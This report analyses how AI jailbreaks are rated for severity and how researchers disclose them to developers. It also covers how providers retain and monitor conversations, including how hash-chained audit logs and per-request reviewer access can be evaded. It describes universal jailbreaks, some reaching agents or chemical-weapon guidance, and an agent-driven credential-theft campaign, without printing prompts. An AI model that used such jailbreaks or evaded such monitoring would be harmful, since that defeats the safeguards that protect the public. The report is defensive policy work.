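If a jailbroken Grok counts as a tool already available to attackers, Grok's weak safeguards lower the severity scores of jailbreaks of other companies' models. The lower scores accurately reflect what attackers gain, but they create a bad incentive, because a company could cite a careless competitor as a reason not to fix its own model.

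Assessors also have to judge whether an output would help an expert. An experienced hacker can say whether a piece of code would save her ten minutes or a week, but another hacker may disagree. A better test would be to give similar tasks to two groups of experts, only one of which has the jailbroken model, and compare the results. That takes time, but a company often has to choose its response within hours.

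The emphasis on experts is debatable. Beginners far outnumber experts, so a jailbreak that turns beginners into competent attackers could lead to more attacks than one that makes a few professionals faster. The draft seems to partly account for this, since Mitchell reports that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or money an attack requires.

Assessors have the most discretion when deciding whether to raise a level. Anthropic states that its list of reasons for doing so is incomplete, so an assessor who is worried enough can nearly always find one. In June, officials could have argued that there was no immediate fix, because the new classifier took about two weeks to arrive. The draft is unclear about whether experts may raise a finding that the stop rule has already put at CJS-0, and the answer would have decided the outcome in the Amazon case.

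### The CNAS axes

In the week before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed four axes for government assessors:

- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains.
- Depth is whether it works for a single question, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task.
- Unlocks means how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is already available to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
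- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Of the CNAS axes, universality resembles breadth in CJS, unlocks resembles capability gain, and diffusion covers discoverability and some of ease of weaponization. CJS has no separate axis for depth, which is a real omission because an agent that can carry out an entire attack is much more dangerous than a chatbot that answers one question about it. Before Fable 5's release, the UK's AI Security Institute got a jailbreak to work on single questions within hours and, as CNAS notes, extended it to agents within days. That extension would count as an increase in depth on the CNAS axes, but CJS could reflect it only indirectly, probably in the capability gain score.

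CNAS also gives an example of how a single severity score can leave out a lot. In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Its universality was high, but it had hardly spread, because only one expert government team knew of it. A developer should fix such a jailbreak urgently, but has little reason to take the model offline immediately.

CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes. It proposes that officials weigh them and choose a response, from fixing the particular jailbreak to verifying users' identities or cutting off public access. Officials could also protect likely targets, for example by helping to secure their computer systems. This allows more sensible decisions than adding up scores, but two officials could reach different conclusions from the same facts, and a shared scale is meant to reduce such disagreement.

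### What happened with software flaws

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as the kind of standard that jailbreaks lack. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* notes that Log4Shell got a 10.0, based on its impact and how easily attackers could exploit it. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is rated CJS-0, even though the flaw is still disastrous on an unpatched server. Both ratings are reasonable because CJS rates what the jailbreak adds, while CVSS rates the flaw itself.

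CVSS became a common way to describe how severe software flaws are, but it proved a poor guide to which ones to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the US government and many companies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. It cites research that found this approach no better than choosing flaws at random.

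Security teams developed other tools to fill the gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that ranking flaws this way can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. Another method replaces the total score with a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an action. The *SSVC Calculator*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is a prototype of this method. Organisations that write software patches can use a different tree from those that install them. CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with this approach.

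CJS has some of the same gaps. None of its axes covers whether anyone is using the jailbreak, although Anthropic mentions active use when describing its response to the worst cases. AI companies could add this information more easily than most software makers can, because they run their models on their own servers and can often search the conversation logs for a technique. A software maker usually can't see attacks on its customers.

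Resilient Cyber also points out that the scale ignores where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic can't know the details of every product built on its models, so its customers would have to adjust the rating themselves, which most organisations never did with CVSS.

### Is it legitimate to add the scores?

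The scores on each axis are ordinal, so a 2 is worse than a 1 but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding them can give very different jailbreaks the same total. For example, a jailbreak that gives experts something very dangerous through a narrow, difficult and secret technique scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis. Its total is the same as that of a jailbreak that is a slight nuisance in every respect and scores 1 on each axis. Both start at the same level, wherever the boundaries between levels lie.

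There is a decent argument for adding, though. The expected harm from a jailbreak is roughly a product: the harm from one attack, times the number of possible attacks, times the chance that someone obtains and uses the technique. If each point represents the same multiple of risk, adding points is equivalent to multiplying risks, because

$$\log(abc)=\log a+\log b+\log c.$$

If each point triples the risk, two extra points make a jailbreak nine times as risky, whichever axes they come from. Anthropic describes its scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which fits this interpretation. The stop rule also fits, because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero.

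The argument works only if a point for discoverability adds about as much risk as a point for capability gain. Anthropic's draft provides no evidence for that, and it seems unlikely to be true across the whole scale.

The Frontier Model Forum's version probably avoids the worst results. It scores four components from zero to three and groups them into severity and likelihood. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers very little should not get a high rating just because it is well known and easy to use.

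### Developers grading themselves

Companies have an interest in low ratings for their own models, especially after a jailbreak led the government to restrict two models. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own scoring system. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* objects to Anthropic's role in setting standards for the industry, although it agrees that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most.

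The Forum's involvement spreads control among several companies, but all of them are developers with a shared interest in avoiding shutdowns. Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the work to an organisation with broader membership, ideally OWASP, a software security foundation that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The founding members of that project include the writer and people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency. The move would make the standard more independent, but not fully, because developers would still be involved.

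CNAS would have government testers do the grading. They have no commercial reason to play down a jailbreak, but a government can have other motives. In the Fable 5 case, officials may have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos as well as the jailbreak. Outsiders could check any assessor's grading much more easily if the assessor published the score on each axis and named the models used for comparison. Independent testers with access to the technique could then repeat the comparison without having to trust the company or the government.

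FAR.AI's tests show that outsiders can already estimate how broadly a jailbreak works and how much effort it takes to find. It is harder to measure how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, because the tester also has to establish what the attacker could have done without it.

### When every model improves

A moving baseline can make a steady increase in danger look harmless. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time with existing tools, and each of five new models, once jailbroken, raises that rate by four percentage points. If each model becomes part of the baseline before the next one arrives, assessors may give all five jailbreaks low ratings because each adds little, even though together they raise the success rate to 30%.

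Larger jumps in ability can stop counting towards the score in the same way. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a "step-change" over earlier models. It could find complex vulnerabilities, turn them into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. While few people have access to such a model, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability is very serious. Once several public models freely offer that ability, the same jailbreak scores zero, even if most organisations have not improved their defences.

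Anthropic's approach is still right for judging a single jailbreak. Blocking an output does little good if attackers can get it elsewhere, and blocking it may stop defenders from using the model to find and fix the same flaws. The Forum also stresses that a score of zero means developers can handle a jailbreak through their normal policies, not that it is harmless or that they should ignore it.

But neither scale can show whether AI models as a whole are becoming too dangerous. That requires a separate measurement against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a particular date. In the example above, this would show the full rise from 10% to 30%.

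### Dangers other than hacking

CJS covers only cyberattacks, and *Explained* describes the Forum's framework as a measure of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon would have no rating on Anthropic's scale, although it could be more dangerous than most cyber jailbreaks.

The axes would need some changes for chemistry or biology. Breadth matters less if one correct set of instructions could kill many people. Capability gain is also harder to test. A security researcher can run an exploit on a spare computer, but nobody can safely make a weapon to find out whether a model's instructions work. Assessors would have to rely more on scientists' judgement and on tests with harmless substitutes.

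Some existing tools do cover these subjects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, includes a test for answers about anthrax. The test looks for specific technical content, weights some items more than others and requires a score of at least 70%. This makes grading more consistent, but an answer can contain a lot of correct detail without telling a trained biologist anything new. The CNAS axes apply to any subject and explicitly account for what is already available, so they may be a better starting point for a general scale.

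## How outside researchers report jailbreaks

A company can't grade or fix a jailbreak until the report reaches someone who understands it. Amazon's researchers could tell Anthropic about theirs directly, but most outsiders depend on the channels companies offer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compare the main companies' channels in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and find nearly all inadequate. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Both know the channels well and have a stake in changing them.

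### Finding the right inbox

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which flaws each channel covered. OpenAI, for example, has a form for harmful content and several bug bounties, which are programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March excludes jailbreaks, although its name suggests it would cover them.

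The forms in the survey also range from 7 to 53 fields. Most ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text, although developers also need to know the version and whether the researcher used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Only two ask whether the flaw is already public, though the people who triage reports consider this information critical.

Even a good report may not reach the staff who can fix the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams. FAR.AI has many such contacts, and in Gleave's experience companies listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a fix.

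### Five routes compared

| Route | Who may submit | Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Who grades | Promised reply | Sharing with other affected companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks (HackerOne) | Anyone | No | Anthropic | A review, with no deadline in the announcements | Allowed |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes, even for fixed jailbreaks | Anthropic, with an internal rubric | No deadline in the rules | Only with Anthropic's consent |
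| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes, for all findings | OpenAI | No deadline in the announcement | Unclear under the NDA |
| Google, feedback inside the product | Any user | No | Google | None | Not addressed |
| xAI, safety email address | Anyone | No | xAI | None | Not addressed |

Anthropic's cyber programme covers only Fable 5 and doesn't pay researchers. They may publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, which makes the programme the most open of the five routes.

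On 30 June Anthropic also announced that it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock. A follow-up post by Anthropic in early July invited submissions to the HackerOne programme but didn't mention the team, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave didn't mention it in August either. There appears to be no public account since then of whether the team is operating or how quickly it responds. Constant staffing would help with jailbreaks reported at night or on weekends, but it would have made little difference to the Amazon finding, which Anthropic had received promptly and considered minor.

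The biology bounties pay well but restrict what participants can say. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Accepted researchers get free access to a model with the current classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all five of its biosafety questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

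Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own pages concentrate on biology, so a jailbreak for chemical weapons may not fit either programme. Researchers could still email Anthropic, which gives an address for jailbreaks in the May 2026 HackerOne rules of its separate bounty for ordinary security flaws, although that bounty excludes jailbreaks. In the same rules, Anthropic promises an acknowledgement within three business days and protection from legal action, but it is unclear whether either promise applies to jailbreaks. The legal protection matters because testing for harmful outputs can itself break a company's terms of use.

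Google sends people to the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found that users can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but get no acknowledgement and can't track what happens next. Users can also file a legal complaint, though Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer and have no place to explain the method that produced it.

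xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excludes model behaviour from its bounty and gives an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply. This is one report from over a year ago, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him. But a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether it is safe to publish, or whether to try to reach someone else at the company.

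### Why companies want secrecy

The case for secrecy is strong in biology. If a researcher posts a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it, anyone can use it the same day. Answers the model has already given may stay dangerous even after the fix, because correct instructions for making a pathogen will still work.

This justifies keeping the prompts and answers confidential, but not stopping researchers from ever revealing that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current agreements mainly protect the companies' reputations. Under their proposal, an NDA could still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected companies at any time.

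Strict terms may also put off the people a company most needs. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Commenters on the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's biology bounty, and one commenter interested in the subject said the NDA was a lot to ask.

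Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because the Fable 5 shutdown put it under pressure to show that it had a credible process. That is plausible, but cyber and biological jailbreaks also differ, because defenders can repair a software flaw that a jailbreak reveals but have no equally quick fix for a biological weapon.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

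OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its first bug bounty in 2023, saying they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechTarget). Google similarly argues that such problems need long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them, since Anthropic trained its new classifier in only about two weeks.

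A developer can accept a report of a universal jailbreak without promising a quick or complete fix, so the fact that jailbreaks are harder to fix than ordinary bugs doesn't explain why a company would have no proper channel for such reports. A company can also accept these reports without paying for every prompt that makes a chatbot swear. Companies have good reason not to pay for those prompts, and OpenAI's safety bounty explicitly excludes them.

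Companies may also ignore jailbreak reports because they fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The two have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason. Doing so would also be risky, because the researcher would still have a copy of the emailed report.

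### How software security handles it

Software researchers and companies had a similar argument decades ago and settled on coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the software's maker a limited time to fix it (the embargo) and then publishes, even if the maker has ignored the report. If several makers are affected, a coordinator can handle the process. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. It accepts reports, arranges fixes with the affected companies and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out.

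The embargoes are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives other companies 30 days, down from 90, to fix serious flaws that Anthropic reports to them, and 45 days to fix less serious ones. The change starts in January 2027, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, will also reach 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic argues that if one AI model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too, so secrecy protects users for less time.

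The same reasoning applies to many jailbreaks. FAR.AI found its universal jailbreaks by combining techniques that were already public, so other people could probably find them too. Yet the new deadlines cover only flaws that Anthropic reports to others, and Anthropic's biology bounty sets no date after which a researcher may publish anything.

### When one jailbreak works on several models

Jailbreaks suit coordinated disclosure better than software flaws do in one respect, because a company that runs its own model can update it for everyone at once. Software users have to install a patch, so Anthropic waits another 30 days after a patch is available before publishing the full technical details of a software flaw. But a company's fix for a jailbreak may leave variants working, and a published prompt gives attackers a good starting point for finding them.

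A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models. But in FAR.AI's comparison of four models, the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Anyone coordinating a report across companies therefore has to test the jailbreak on each model.

Suppose a jailbreak works on models from three companies. The first company fixes the problem in 5 days, the second takes 20 and the third never replies. If the researcher publishes the prompt on day 5, attackers have 15 days to use it on the second company's model and no time limit on the third's. If the researcher waits for all three, the public never hears about the jailbreak. Setting a 30-day deadline for publication gives the first two companies time to fix the problem and puts pressure on the third,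 but publishing the prompt would still give attackers a method that works on the third company's model.

The best compromise is probably to publish in stages. On day 30, the researcher could name the affected companies, describe how serious the jailbreak is and state which companies have fixed it, but withhold the prompt. This would embarrass any company that hadn't fixed the jailbreak without giving attackers instructions. For the most dangerous biological jailbreaks, the prompt may have to stay secret permanently. Disclosure also works badly for models that people can download, because the developer can't update copies that have already been downloaded.

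The two weak models in FAR.AI's test came from xAI and Google, which also have the weakest reporting routes of the companies compared here. Four companies are too few to show that either weakness causes the other. Both companies could have tested their models against the public techniques without waiting for an outside report, so better reporting routes would help only if they were willing to act on the reports.

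### Proposals for a shared system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would check researchers' identities, grade their reports by a common standard and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers and release statistics on how long each company takes to fix its models. Those statistics would be its main leverage, since it couldn't force developers to fix anything. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it a target for theft by criminals and foreign intelligence services.

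Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared reporting infrastructure in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Longpre and colleagues have since built some of it in FLARE-AI, an open-source website. A researcher fills in one form, with six required fields and up to about 30 in total, and chooses which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. The site doesn't store reports by default, which reduces the risk that they will be stolen. The form also asks whether a report involves child sexual abuse material and sends those cases to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.

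Sending a working jailbreak to many inboxes risks a leak, so it may be safer to send it to CERT/CC first. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC's existing reporting system, where specialists review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. FLARE-AI was still a demo when it launched in July. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them.

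CNAS proposes that the US government handle jailbreak reports through a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. Officials would also share reports across the government, authorise public disclosure and meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Developers would find officials harder to ignore than an email from a stranger. But researchers might hesitate to report a minor jailbreak to the government after one contributed to a worldwide shutdown. The NSA also spies on foreign targets and might want to keep a useful jailbreak secret. An independent coordinator with a fixed deadline would be better placed to decide on publication, with government testers supplying the technical comparison.

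Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can already share some of this information under an agreement the Forum arranged. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass jailbreak reports to competitors, though outsiders would have trouble seeing private exchanges. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Even a yearly count of shared jailbreaks would help researchers decide whether telling one company is enough.

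## Who may read retained conversations

To find out who else has used a reported jailbreak, someone has to search stored conversations, most of which involve no misuse. AI companies therefore have to decide how long to keep conversations, who may open them and who oversees the people who do. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began handing part of this work to their business customers.

### Why one request is often not enough

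A safety classifier can check each request as it arrives, and the company can then discard the text. That works if the request is harmful by itself, but not if the harm is apparent only when several requests are read together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

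Stolen passwords and access keys cause a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a thief's requests look ordinary individually, and the theft shows up only as a change in the customer's usual traffic. Attackers can also divide the work among AI agents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

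A company has to keep some information from each request to detect such patterns, but many customers can't let an AI company read what they send. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as data that only certain people may see. Even storing the data can be a problem, because a bank that adds a company to the list of those holding its data has to notify its own customers and change contracts.

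### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Until June 2026, eligible businesses could use any Claude model with zero data retention, so Anthropic stored none of their conversations. Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models on 9 June, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a retention period of 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The change did not affect consumer accounts because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

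By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations retained under this rule. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open one, and only through a controlled access path, for example after an automated system has flagged the content as potentially harmful. A "tamper-proof log" records every access. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

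These limits are meaningful, but they leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. The company can allow access to conversations for reasons other than a flag, and it decides what its systems flag. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years. A mistaken flag could therefore expose a harmless conversation to a reviewer and keep it on file much longer than 30 days.

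The period is also short for some investigations. In the invented chemistry case, the analyst searched the logs back to the model's release. If the model had been out for 90 days and the company deleted unflagged conversations after 30, the search would miss those from the first 60 days, or about two thirds of them if use was steady. Anthropic argues that it needs to store data for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security points out that it doesn't argue that the period must be 30 days. Thirty days may simply be the industry's habit, since OpenAI and Microsoft use it too.

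Anthropic expected to lose business over the rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted the rule would be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because this would have exposed its private test questions.

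### What zero data retention leaves behind

A provider may still store some data under ZDR. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company's normal abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and it keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. ZDR excludes the customer's content from these logs, but some features still need temporary storage. For instance, a cache that speeds up repeated prompts may hold encrypted data derived from them for up to 24 hours. Other features aren't compatible with ZDR at all.

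OpenAI also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for manual review, even if the customer has ZDR, because US law requires providers to report this material.

A ZDR customer may therefore have left some trace for an investigator to find, but it is unlikely to show how a jailbreak worked. Unless the customer kept its own copy of the conversations, that evidence is probably gone.

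### Microsoft's controls on reviewers

Microsoft has published more detail than Anthropic about how its reviewers get access to retained conversations. It runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud, where OpenAI can't see customers' prompts. The September 2024 revision of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes controls for the prompts and outputs that Microsoft stores for up to 30 days to detect abuse.

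Reviewers can open only data that the monitoring system has flagged. They retrieve it one request at a time, using request IDs, so they can't browse everything a customer has written. They must use secure access workstations, which are locked-down computers reserved for sensitive work. They also need just-in-time approval, which means they have no permanent access and a team manager must approve them each time they need access. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there.

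Each control addresses a different risk. The request IDs stop employees from browsing conversations out of curiosity, the workstations make it harder for malware on an office laptop to reach the data, and the approvals mean that a second person knows about the access. The approvals are probably the weakest of the three, because the team manager who grants them works closely with the reviewers and may have a backlog to clear. Someone outside the team would be more independent.

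Retrieving requests one by one also makes it harder to determine the full extent of an attack. If the monitoring system links ten requests to an attack but misses an eleventh, a reviewer can open the ten but has no ID for the eleventh and is unlikely to find it. The privacy control therefore works well only if the automated search is good.

Customers with sensitive data and a low risk of misuse could apply to turn the storage off. If approved, Microsoft kept none of their prompts or outputs, so human review was impossible. These customers could check in their account settings that content logging was off. Most customers of AI companies can't check even that, although the check confirms only the setting, not what the servers do.

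### Making changes to an audit log visible

All these access rules depend on an accurate record of who opened which conversation. A reviewer who reads a conversation without good reason has a motive to alter that record. Linking the entries with hashes is a common way to expose such changes.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. If $e_n$ is the content of entry $n$ and $H$ is the hash function, then the hash of that entry is

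$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n).$$

Here is an invented log with three entries. Real hashes are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, reviewer A opens conversation 311 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:15, reviewer A opens conversation 508 | 7c1e | b04d |
| 3 | 09:40, reviewer B opens conversation 311 | b04d | 29fa |

Suppose reviewer A had no reason to open conversation 508 and changes the number in entry 2 to 311. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 will get e833, but entry 3 still contains b04d, so the auditor can tell that someone has altered the log. Deleting entry 2 would also leave a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow an entry whose hash is 7c1e.

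If reviewer A controls the whole log, he can replace b04d with e833 in entry 3 and recalculate the last hash too, making the chain consistent again. To catch this, someone else has to hold a copy of the original last hash, 29fa. For example, the company could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, so that nobody could rewrite older entries unnoticed.

A hash chain also can't reveal the loss of its latest entries. If entry 3 disappears, entries 1 and 2 still match, and only a separately stored copy of 29fa would show that something is missing. The chain doesn't prevent false entries either. If reviewer A logs in with a colleague's password, the log will contain the wrong name and every hash will still be correct. An engineer who opens conversations through a tool that doesn't write to the log leaves no entry to check.

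Anthropic's help page doesn't specify how its tamper-proof log works. The company could use a hash chain, or storage that allows new entries but no changes. It promises that reviewers can't suppress or modify the record, but the engineers who run the log might still be able to. Eligible organisations can add "access transparency audit logs". If these show customers each time an employee opens their data, as the name suggests, customers could ask about any access they don't understand.

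### Leaving the conversations with the customer

Both companies then proposed ways to search for patterns without letting their staff read the text. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two versions of PSP. In the ZDR version, the conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. In the other, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. In both versions, automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. If they find one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

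EFS keeps the 30-day requirement but lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, explained the process to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The cloud service runs Anthropic software that occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer gets an alert with details of the related transcripts. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the data.

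The alert to the customer is a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, it includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, and the customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

It is less clear how the team reads the transcripts. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Customers may have to match the transcript IDs with their own logs. A customer whose only record is EFS could get an alert and have nothing readable to investigate.

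| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who holds the keys | Who gets the alert | Who reviews | What the provider's staff see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The provider, or eligible customers who opt in | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Conversations opened through the controlled path |
| EFS with all options on | Customer | Customer | Customer and Anthropic | Customer | The alert and monitoring metadata |
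| PSP, customer storage | Customer | Customer | Customer in full, OpenAI in brief | Customer | Category and severity |
| PSP, OpenAI storage (August design) | OpenAI | Customer | Customer in full, OpenAI in brief | Customer | Category and severity |

Customers have to opt in separately to EFS's storage, keys and fully automated review, so a business could use only some of these protections.

The two designs are more alike than the companies' earlier positions were. In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia contrasted those positions in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic's retention rule was meant to give it enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI planned to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Under EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's approach. Gogia also argued that ZDR only moves forensic work to the customer, a criticism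 that applies equally to both designs.

### How far the rollout has got

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. According to Help Net Security, EFS is supported on Anthropic's own Claude Platform, the Amazon Web Services version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Exame reports that on the Claude Platform, EFS covers requests made through the main Messages interface, but not uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The exclusion of agent sessions matters because harm can develop gradually over a long session.

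OpenAI started rolling out PSP in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI's documentation now lists ZDR with PSP for customers who set up their own storage. It also lists Private Retention with PSP, in which OpenAI stores the logs. OpenAI can require particular customers to use this version for particular models after written notice. The documentation describes those logs as encrypted and closed to human review unless the law requires review, but it doesn't repeat the August promise that customers would control the keys. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many customers use either version.

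Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their internal business applications until they move to EFS. Real-time classifiers still check their requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer if a customer misuses it. But without stored conversations, Anthropic can't run the cross-request search for these customers that it called essential in August. Presumably the company judged them to be low-risk or decided that it couldn't keep losing them.

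### Staff access and software access

In both systems, the provider's software has to decrypt and read a conversation to scan it, wherever the customer stores it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is therefore a different promise from "our systems can't see it". Customers have to trust that the software reports only what the company has described, and that an update won't make it report more. As of September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

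OpenAI is testing a more ambitious system called Private Inference, which would run the model inside an isolated hardware environment. This approach, called confidential computing, is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while they are being processed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed alpha test on 25 November.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues for such methods in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. They include remote attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of which software it is running. Customers could then check part of a privacy promise for themselves. Tetali also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are particularly awkward because a safety team may need to change a classifier within hours of discovering a jailbreak, but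 a customer who has approved one version of the software has to decide whether to trust the next.

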